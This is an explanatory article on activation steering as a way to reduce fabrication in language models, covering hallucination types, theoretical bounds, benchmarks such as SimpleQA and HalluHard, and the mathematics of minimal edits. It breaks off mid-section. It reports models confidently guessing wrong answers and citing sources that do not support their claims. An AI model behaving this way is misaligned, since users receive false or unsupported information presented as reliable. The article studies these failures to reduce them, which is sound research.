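# Steering language models away from fabrication: reliability, side effects and transfer

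## What fabrication is and what steering does to a model

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their output is fluent and often correct, but some of it is false. Researchers use "hallucination" broadly for any output that is false or that lacks support in a document the user supplied. Fabrication is the narrower case in which the model invents a specific claim, such as a book title or a date of birth, when it lacks the knowledge.

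Steering is a family of methods that try to reduce fabrication by changing the long lists of numbers a model computes as it produces each word. These methods are attractive because the change can be small and need little computation. It is uncertain whether they can make a model fabricate less without making it worse at other things, and whether a change worked out on one subject or model helps on another.

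### How a language model writes

The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is represented as a list of numbers, typically thousands long, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, so the list after any layer is the original list plus everything the layers so far have added. This list, for one token at one layer, is called an activation.

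Two kinds of component add to the running total. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a name in the middle of an article can reach the place where the answer begins. A feed-forward block processes each token separately. It consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the running total and adds to it in proportion to the strength of that response.

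After the last layer the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, write the score of token t as

z_t = u_t · r + b_t

where r is the final running total, u_t is a list of numbers that the model stores for that token, and b_t is a constant, often zero. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text. Nothing in this loop checks whether the sentence is true.

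Because r is a sum, each candidate token's score is also a sum, and every head and feed-forward block raises or lowers it by a definite amount. Nguyen and colleagues use this to study abstention, meaning a reply such as "I don't know". They compute the difference between the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention. Across ten models, the sign of this difference, computed before the model had written anything, matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The activations at the end of the question therefore largely determine whether the model will answer, so an edit could act there.

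### One question, several ways to be wrong

Huang (2026) opens *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* with a case that separates most of the errors people lump together. A passage names the previous holder of an office, and the user asks who holds it today. For example, an old newspaper article might name Dunne as harbour master of a small port, but Okello has since replaced him.

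If the model answers "Dunne", it is faithful to the article and wrong. If it answers "Okello" from memory, it is right, but nothing in the article supports it. Had the user asked who held the post according to the article, "Dunne" would have been the correct reply. Faithfulness and truth are therefore separate properties, and a method can improve one while damaging the other. The false or unsupported replies also differ in where they come from:

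| Reply | Source of the claim | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Dunne", with the article at hand | The article, read as if it were current | Faithful but false |
| "Dunne", with no article | Training text from before the change | Outdated fact |
| "The mayor runs the port" | A mistaken belief common in training text | Repeated misconception |
| "Dunne left after a collision", in a summary of the article | Nothing in the article | Unfaithful summary |
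| "Peter Lang, appointed in 2021" | Nothing at all | Fabrication |

The rows overlap a little. The collision in the summary may be invented, and a correct "Okello" can come with an invented date of appointment. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. An outdated fact needs newer information, a misconception needs better sources, and for "Peter Lang" the best available reply may be that the model doesn't know.

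A model can also answer "Dunne" when it has learned the newer name, an error that is easy to mistake for ignorance. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it was. Over 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2% in the names-only version of the test. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own. Hu and colleagues attribute this to an association that is common in the training text outweighing the rarer one needed to answer the question. Their evidence is behavioural, so the internal competition they describe is an interpretation. But it fits the harbour case well, since a model could give the old name if far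 more text pairs the port with Dunne than with Okello.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test for this difference by asking the same question in about ten wordings, without adding hints. If any wording brings out the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, which is close to what fabrication means here. If none does but the model admits uncertainty under some wording, they don't count it as a hallucination. Trying more wordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on how much knowledge is inaccessible.

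Kim and colleagues then re-ran 14 existing hallucination methods and found that the ones meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. So when steering lowers a model's hallucination score, the model may be retrieving more of the facts it already had while fabricating almost as much as before. Papers also define "confabulation" differently. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next, which is a different test.

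### Why models fabricate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, partly explains why models fabricate. Developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that define it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Statements in the text aren't labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to learning from photographs of pets. A program can learn to sort cats from dogs because the two look different, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out each animal's birthday. Similarly, a model can learn spelling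 from patterns in text, but it can't work out a harbour master's name that way.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a formal result about calibrated models. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated in the paper's sense if the claims it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

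The argument goes like this. Take n training documents, each stating one arbitrary fact that no rule could predict. Some facts appear many times, some once, and a great many never. How likely is the next document to state a fact that is not yet in the collection? A classic estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once. A calibrated model has to give about that share of its own output to claims it has never seen. Yet it has no way to tell the true unseen claims from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous. So nearly all of that share comes out false. In symbols, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

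hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once ÷ n) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when the collection is large and the facts have many plausible wrong versions. The theorem also assumes that, on average, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true.

The bound does not explain why models would fabricate facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of published articles, although models have been notorious for this. It also does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or contradictions of a supplied document, since one can check the output against the document. In the harbour case, it accounts for "Peter Lang" but not for the invented collision.

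The original setting had no questions in it, only free-running text, and no abstentions. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 by comparing writing with a simpler task, that of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a set threshold. They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (valid replies ÷ wrong replies) − δ

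where δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates against one right date and one "I don't know", so the middle term nearly vanishes. If the model cannot sort true birthdays from false ones, it cannot write them correctly either. Their headline example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some correction terms from that 20%. Worked out, and leaving δ aside, they come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples and about twelve with a million, so the rule of thumb is good only at scale.

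Developers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant, which reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues attribute what remains to the benchmarks used to test models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A small GPT-5 model got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest, so it ranks lower on accuracy.

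Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this incentive directly in a later journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. On SimpleQA, this filter reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated a penalty for wrong answers and the scoring applied it, the filter improved all four models' scores. Any steering method that works by making a model abstain will likewise look like a loss on an ordinary leaderboard. Given how developers select models, it is plausible that the pursuit of high accuracy scores produced the habit of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure this. Human feedback may also contribute. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025),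 the human raters whose preferences guide later training often favour confident answers over hedged ones, and the model learns that preference.

A model can still avoid fabrication by abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, but it then loses some of the calibration that pretraining produced. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates from a database of questions and a calculator. It would answer what it has stored and otherwise output "I don't know". It would also be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, as the theorem requires of any model that makes no errors. In the harbour case, a model that abstains would reply that the article names Dunne and that it cannot tell whether he still holds the post.

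The argument is sound but limited. A lookup table either contains an answer or does not, but whether a model with broad, patchy knowledge can identify which of its answers are guesses is an empirical question. OpenAI's own example illustrates the difficulty: a model with no Māori can safely decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge its own confidence. Results from training are somewhat encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Changing pretraining itself looks riskier, which is a reason to intervene afterwards instead. Santosh Vempala told IBM Think, IBM's own publication, that penalising "I don't know" less during pretraining might reduce overall performance, because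 nobody fully understands why next-token training works as well as it does.

### What steering changes

In its simplest form steering is one line of algebra:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers of the same length as h, and α is the steering strength. The model then processes h' as it would any other activation. A common way to find v is to run the model on two sets of examples, such as invented answers and honest ones, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. Any other differences between the sets, such as length, topic or tone, also end up in v.

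Suppose such an edit acts on the final running total, and hold the model's last rescaling step fixed. By the scoring formula, the score of token t then changes by α(u_t · v). The gap between a token that begins an answer and one that begins an abstention changes by α(u_answer − u_abstain) · v, which is the same for every question for a given pair of tokens. The edit therefore stops the model from naming Peter Lang, but it also stops the model from giving correct answers that had only a slim lead over "I don't know". Edits at earlier layers are less rigid, because later heads and feed-forward blocks take the altered total as input and may respond differently to different questions. Huang also describes edits that recompute the push from the current activation, so that both its direction and its size can vary.

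Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning target the same errors by other means. Prompting changes the tokens the model reads, for instance by adding "check the date of the article". Retrieval also changes the input, by adding evidence such as the port's current staff page. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later answer. Steering a model as it writes leaves the prompt and weights unchanged and can be switched off at any token. One variant of steering uses activations as a training target and changes the weights, which makes it less distinct from fine-tuning.

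Of these, only retrieval can supply a fact when the question is asked. If Okello's name was in neither the training data nor the prompt, no value of α will produce it except by luck. Steering can help the model recall something it has stored, change how much it relies on the article rather than memory, or make it more likely to abstain. These aims can conflict. Steering the model to rely on the supplied text makes it more faithful to that text, but also more likely to give the wrong answer, "Dunne". Huang describes the same problem in methods that adjust token scores directly. If a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token that depends most on the passage.

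### The case for steering, in five premises

The argument that steering can make a model's factual output reliable depends on five claims, which build on one another and must all be true.

1. A separable tendency to fabricate exists inside the model. Activations must differ between an invented "Peter Lang" and a correct but equally obscure name, and the difference must be more than unfamiliarity or a hesitant tone.
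2. Changing that tendency reduces fabrication. A pattern can predict invention without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts rain. Huang accordingly asks for controls such as pushes of the same size in random directions.
3. Less fabrication means reliable output. A model that reads the old article and answers "Dunne" has fabricated nothing and is still wrong, and a model that declines every question fabricates nothing and is useless.
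4. The model's other abilities survive. The same activations carry grammar, arithmetic, reasoning and the refusal of dangerous requests, and a vector that moves one of these may move the others.
5. The result transfers across subjects and sizes. A vector built from birthdays would have to work on harbour masters. Between models the demand is looser, since models of different sizes often use lists of different lengths and a vector cannot simply be copied across; what would have to transfer there is the recipe for finding one.

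## What would count as reliable factual output

Suppose steering stops a model from inventing "Peter Lang, appointed in 2021" as the harbour master. The model then does one of four things: it gives the right name, Okello; it abstains; it gives a vaguer answer, such as "an official at the port authority"; or it invents somebody else. A test that checks only whether Peter Lang's name is absent would count all four as successes, although the last is no improvement.

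Vaguer answers are the hardest to value. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date. If the model has grounds for autumn but not for the day, the second reply is the best available because it is as specific as the evidence allows. But "an official runs the port" is true of nearly every port and gives the user no useful information. A model can also abstain from only part of a question. Huang gives the case of a document that includes the place of an event but not the time. A reply that gives the place and withholds the date is more useful than a refusal of the whole question, but a simple count of refusals doesn't capture this difference. Some methods deliberately give up detail for reliability. Conformal factuality, which Huang reviews, splits a draft into separate claims, scores the uncertainty of each and deletes the least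 reliable. Its guarantee holds on average over similar questions, not for any single answer, and the remaining text can be correct but contain little information.

### Why steering cannot supply a missing fact

If a fact is in neither the prompt nor the training data, a steered model can get it right only by luck. For an unknown birthday, the chance of naming the right day is 1 in 365 with or without steering, because the prompt, the weights and a vector built from other people's birthdays contain no information about the date. Recomputing the vector from the current activation doesn't help, because the activation comes from the prompt and the weights. The only way around this is to build the vector from examples that contain the answer, which requires someone to know it already.

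With a stored fact, the information is already there and the edit only has to let it through. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, illustrate this with a question whose right answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. They read off the token probabilities at each layer as if it were the last. "Seattle" is probable throughout, while "Olympia" gains most of its probability in the later layers. Their method, also called DoLa, rewards tokens that gain late:

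score of t = log p_last(t) − log p_early(t)

If both layers give Seattle 50%, its score is 0. If Olympia goes from 10% to 40%, its score is log 4, or about 1.4, so the model outputs Olympia even though Seattle is still more probable at the last layer. At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the top token's, since otherwise it might promote nonsense. DoLa edits token scores, not activations, so it is related to steering but not a form of it. It has the same limit, though. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct misinformation the model learned in training.

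Apart from lucky guesses, steering can't raise a model's accuracy above the share of questions whose answers it has stored. If a model has stored the answers to 60% of a set of questions and currently gets 45% right, steering can add at most 15 points. On the other 40%, it can at best produce an abstention or a vaguer answer that is true. Retrieval can raise this limit. With web search, GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign that the test has become too easy for models that can search.

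### Coverage and two kinds of error

Since abstaining is often the right outcome, one number can't describe how reliable a model is. Huang separates three. Let A be the event that the model answers and E the event that its answer is wrong. Then

coverage C = P(A)

selective error = P(E given A)

joint error = P(E and A) = C × selective error

Selective error is the share of the model's answers that are false, and it is the relevant measure for a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. Joint error is the number of false answers per hundred questions asked, including those the model declines. A model that declines every question has a joint error of zero and an undefined selective error.

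The measures can diverge widely, as they do for the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (joint error) | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Coverage | 99% | 48% |
| Selective error | 75.8% | 54.2% |

Joint error falls by about two thirds between the two models, but selective error falls by much less. More than half of the answers the GPT-5 model gives are still wrong.

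A useful baseline is a model that abstains at random. If o4-mini had answered a random 48% of the questions, it would have got about 36% of the full set wrong and 12% right. The GPT-5 model got 26% wrong and 22% right, so it seems to have abstained largely on questions it would have missed, although some of the gap may come from differences in what the two models have stored. A steering method that makes a model abstain should have to beat the same baseline, to show that it does more than make the model answer less often.

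A model is reliable on a given kind of question if its selective error is below what the user can tolerate and its coverage is high enough to be useful. The tolerable error depends on how serious mistakes are. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention scores zero, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(k + 1), which is one half when k is 1 and nine tenths when k is 9. Huang recommends comparing methods at matched coverage where the task permits, so that a method can't come out ahead merely by answering fewer questions.

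### Truth and informativeness

Many steering papers report their main result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions target common misconceptions. For example, one question asks how long to wait before reporting a missing person, and the popular answer, 24 hours, is false. In the open-ended version, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model grades each reply twice, once for truth and once for informativeness. "I have no comment" gets full marks for truth and none for informativeness. The truth score is therefore close to 100% minus the share of all questions answered falsely, and a model can raise it by saying less.

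Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa and an older method, Contrastive Decoding, on LLaMA-33B, an openly available model from Meta. Contrastive Decoding subtracts a smaller model's predictions from those of the larger one. The last two rows are calculated here from the published scores, counting only "I have no comment" as abstention.

| LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA | Unmodified | Contrastive Decoding | DoLa |
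|---|---|---|---|
| True | 62.5% | 81.5% | 56.4% |
| Informative | 69.0% | 45.0% | 92.4% |
| True and informative | 31.7% | 36.7% | 49.1% |
| "I have no comment" | 38.1% | 62.7% | 8.2% |
| Coverage | 61.9% | 37.3% | 91.8% |
| Selective error | 60.6% | 49.6% | 47.5% |

DoLa gives the best joint score, up from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the worst truth score of the three. It made the model answer many questions that it used to decline, and some of the new answers were false. For example, the unmodified model had no comment on the effects of red shoes, while the DoLa version claimed that they make it harder to hide. The share of all questions that received false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. But a given answer was more likely to be true than before, because the number of true answers grew faster than the number of false ones.

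Contrastive Decoding halved the number of falsehoods, mostly by declining to answer. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as DoLa. Which method is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. If true and informative replies earn one point and false ones lose k points, DoLa scores higher only when k is below about 0.5. A penalty that low may be acceptable for a trivia game. For a question about drug doses, Contrastive Decoding is clearly the better choice, though neither method is reliable enough for that use.

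LLaMA-33B is unusual. On the 7B, 13B and 65B versions, DoLa raised truth as well, by 11.7, 10.0 and 4.1 points. Chuang and colleagues describe the truth gains as consistent, but their 33B result contradicts this. The 33B model probably differs because, unmodified, it declined to answer twice as often as any of the others, so it had more safe abstentions to lose. Inference-Time Intervention, an early steering method, also reports a joint score, and its gain needs to be broken down in the same way.

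### Judging longer answers

A short question usually has one answer to check, but a paragraph can be partly right. Even a short answer such as "Okello, appointed in 2021" may combine a correct name with an invented date. FreshQA, a test of questions whose answers change over time, has two grading modes for this reason. In relaxed mode, an answer with the right name can be marked correct despite the wrong date, while strict mode checks every assertion. The choice of mode can greatly affect the measured improvement. According to Huang, adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised accuracy by 47.0 points in strict mode and 31.4 in relaxed mode.

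Atomic-claim benchmarks such as FActScore and LongFact split a long answer into short statements, check each one against a reference or a web search, and report the share that are supported. Suppose a model makes ten claims, seven of them supported. If steering makes it drop the three unsupported claims and three of the supported ones, its score rises from 70% to 100%, but the reader gets four supported claims instead of seven. Evaluations therefore need to report the number of supported claims along with the percentage.

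The checker also makes mistakes. SAFE, the standard checker for LongFact, uses search-result snippets and never opens the pages themselves. Fan and colleagues point out that it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

The HalluHard benchmark requires the model to cite a source for every factual claim. The judge, a smaller GPT-5 model with search tools, opens each source, including PDFs, and checks whether it exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, so even a true statement fails if its citation is invented. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

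So HalluHard judges whether an answer is grounded, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat outdated information as a separate problem, so a model could cite the old newspaper article, answer "Dunne" and pass. Users do meet this problem. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that many answers were accurate but that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

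HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second model writes two follow-up questions to each, so a conversation has three turns. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations in each of the three non-coding fields and up to five claims from each reply. Abstentions contain no claims to check, so the result is a selective error rate per claim. For coding, the judge reads the whole reply and fails it if it contains even one non-existent package, import or function call. The headline average therefore combines per-claim and per-reply error rates.

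The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supports a claim, whereas the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That comparison used only ten replies, all about research papers. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the differences in the main results are much larger.

### Where current models stand

In February 2026, the best configuration in HalluHard was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, at 30.2%. Without search, the same model hallucinated 60.0% of the time. GPT-5.2-thinking went from 53.8% to 38.2%. For Opus 4.5, the gain from search depended heavily on the field:

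| Claude Opus 4.5 | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% |

On research questions, search reduced bad references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and claims that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with search, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims, so a model with access to the right document may still report it incorrectly. In principle, steering could help with this remaining error, since the model now has access to the missing fact.

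Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. This happens because the model's earlier text becomes part of the prompt. An edit that prevents an early fabrication might therefore also prevent its later copies, although they did not test any edits.

Fan and colleagues tested when models abstain, using 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and papers that do not exist, and others were about obscure real ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training data enough to prompt a guess but too little for the model to get it right. This matters for choosing test questions, because a steering method that suppresses answers about made-up people may be working on the cases that models already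 handle best.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since February. In HalluHard, each company's more capable models hallucinated less, so current rates are probably lower.

AA-Omniscience gives a more recent picture of what models can recall. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built it, and the original version had 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. It reports a "hallucination rate" with an unusual denominator:

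hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it differs from both selective error and joint error. It can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40 has a hallucination rate of 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. If it learns to answer 30 of the declined questions correctly and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, even though the number of wrong answers is the same. Steering that helps a model recall stored facts could therefore look harmful on this measure.

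The benchmark's net score avoids this problem. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions zero, so a model that is right and wrong equally often scores 0. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, only three frontier models scored above 0. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Those rates apply to the 61% of questions that each model did not get right, so Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%.

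Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version that drops questions most models had mastered. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

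Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of questions. Its selective error would then be between 22% and 24%, depending on how many of the remaining replies were partial answers. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 59% right and 5% wrong, with a selective error of at most about 7%. Carbon's accuracy is about nine points lower, but it produces less than a quarter as many falsehoods. It is the more reliable of the two for anyone who can't check the answers, judged by low error at useful coverage.

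The lowest hallucination rate is a poor guide to reliability on its own. Gemini 4 Argon is not in the top three on net score, which implies that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. In September 2026, before the version change, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost certainly declined nearly every question. Such caution can still be useful. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit tool-use workflows, in which an abstention sends the question to a search engine or database.

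## What it means to disrupt a model as little as possible

The fourth premise in the case for steering is that the model's other abilities survive. Designers of steering methods try to ensure this by choosing, from all the edits that would suppress fabrication, the one that disturbs the model least. They can measure disturbance by how far the edit moves the activation, how much it changes the output probabilities, whether it keeps certain internal readings fixed, how many places it touches, or how much it lowers the model's scores on a set of tests. The least disturbing edit depends on the measure, even in a toy model whose activations consist of only two numbers.

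### The shortest edit

Suppose a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) gives each activation h the score w·h, where w is a fixed list of weights and a higher score means that the model is more likely to be fabricating. To bring the score down to a limit τ with the smallest possible movement δ, one solves

minimise ||δ||² subject to w·(h + δ) ≤ τ

If the score is already within the limit, the answer is δ = 0. If not, split δ into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles adds length without affecting the score, so the shortest edit has none of it and must be δ = −cw for some number c. It should also stop as soon as the score reaches τ, which means that w·h − c||w||² = τ. Solving for c gives

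δ = −((w·h − τ) / ||w||²) w

If w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1) and τ = 5, the score is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, which is 5 too high. Since ||w||² is 25, δ = −(5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), an edit of length 1. The new activation, (1.4, 0.2), scores exactly 5.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use this rule to make text less toxic or less negative, or to switch it from English to Spanish. They first set out to find the smallest set of edits across all layers together, where an edit at one layer changes the input to the next. That problem has no simple solution, so they ignored the link between layers and solved for each layer separately. This gives the shortest edit at each layer, but not necessarily the smallest set of edits for the whole model. The method guarantees the probe's score after the edit, but not the content of the text. Stricter limits produced fewer toxic and negative passages, but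 even the strictest did not eliminate them.

The same rule has reduced hallucination in models that describe images. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) replaces the probe with a measure of how strongly the model attends to the image, and edits only when this measure falls below a threshold. With one standard way of picking tokens, the share of captions that named an absent object fell from 47.8% to 40.0% on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The captions still mentioned 77.3% of the objects that were present, down from 78.9%. On another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, a rival method, SPIN, reduced the share of faulty captions to 31.0%, compared with 40.8% for this method, but its captions also left out more real objects.

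Length is an imperfect measure because it depends on arbitrary units. A copy of the toy model could store the first number ten times larger and divide it by ten wherever a later layer uses it. The copy would behave identically, but its shortest edit, converted back to the original units, would be about (−0.01, −1.24) instead of (−0.6, −0.8).

Other distances partly address this. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a movement relative to how widely activations normally vary in that direction. It pushes the activation as far as it can while keeping it within a set distance of the target examples. Some methods rotate the activation and hold its length fixed, but this isn't always the least disruptive option. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, under strong steering, letting the length grow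 modestly reduced perplexity by up to 1.8 times with little change in the intended effect. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a lower value usually means more natural writing.

*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) minimises the movement of a whole population of activations in individual attention heads. The method fits a bell curve to the activations that a classifier labels undesirable, then finds the nearest bell curve whose activations the classifier would label desirable with probability at least 1 − γ. A smaller γ requires a larger edit. Suppose undesirable activations have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the upper limit for a desirable label is 5, and the spread stays the same. The average must then fall to about 3.4 for γ = 5%, and to about 2.7 for γ = 1%. The optimum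 can also squeeze all the activations towards a single point, which would satisfy the classifier but erase the differences between questions, so the paper suggests a minimum spread. As with LiSeCo, the guarantee covers the classifier's label, not whether the text is true.

Length is also a poor guide to how much an edit changes what the model does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied vectors that made a Qwen model put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. It compared these vectors with the natural change in activation when the model reads correct examples of the task instead of shuffled ones. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and scaling them down to natural size removed almost all their effect. Shih and colleagues had picked settings where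 steering worked well, so the ratios may not be typical. But they suggest that an edit short enough to look harmless may not work.

### The edit that changes the output least

A more direct approach is to measure the change in the model's predictions. The usual measure is KL divergence. If p(t) is the original probability of token t and p′(t) its probability after the edit,

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / p′(t))

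with the sum over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For a small edit it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher matrix, records how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Suppose that in the toy model F = diag(4, 1). The cost is then ½(4δ₁² + δ₂²), so moving the first number costs four times as much as moving the second by the same amount. The cheapest edit that lowers the score by 5 is

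δ = −(5 / (wᵀF⁻¹w)) F⁻¹w

Here F⁻¹w is (0.75, 4) and wᵀF⁻¹w is 18.25, so δ is about (−0.21, −1.10). This edit is longer than the earlier one (1.12 compared with 1), but it disrupts the output less (about 0.68 compared with 1.04), because most of the reduction comes from changing the number that affects the output less. The choice of units no longer affects the answer, because F changes with the units.

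*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this matrix for the intermediate layers, where steering usually takes place. The matrix is G = JᵀHJ, where J describes how a small movement at the edited layer shifts the final activation, and H describes how that shift changes the token probabilities. Ordinary steering with a fixed vector implicitly treats G as the identity matrix, which would mean that equal-sized movements in any direction change the token probabilities equally. This was far from true in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 768 numbers per activation. At layer 3, nearly all the sensitivity was in the equivalent of about 18 directions.

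Wang and colleagues tested their method, FishBack, on changes of verb form such as "run" to "runs". They steered each prompt until the new form reached a set probability, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens had shifted relative to one another. The common method of adding a difference between two averages typically caused 1.4 times as much off-target change as FishBack on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. At the deepest layers tested in those models, using G no longer gave a significant advantage over treating all directions alike.

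The common method still did less off-target damage in about 30% of cases. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the formula for that damage is reliable only for very small edits, and useful edits are often larger. In a simulation where Wang and colleagues could compute everything exactly, typical edits were 82 to 1,183 times the size at which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy. The recommended direction still stayed close to the best one.

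Even at the last layer, moving activations in a straight line can distort the output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model predicting numbers from a bell curve with an average of 300. Steering it in a straight line towards the activations for an average of 700 produces predictions that average 500 along the way, but they are much too spread out. The activations that produce a proper bell curve around 500 lie on a bent path, which the straight edit leaves.

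### When other behaviour also changes least

The total KL divergence includes the change that the edit is supposed to make, so only the remainder reflects side effects. An edit that minimises the total does not necessarily minimise the remainder, but Wang and colleagues prove that it does if the target concept is separable.

Consider the pairs "run"/"runs" and "walk"/"walks". The concept is separable if the odds of the "-s" form against the plain form are the same for every pair. The model's prediction then factors into a choice of content (running, walking or something else) and a choice of verb form, and the total divergence splits accordingly:

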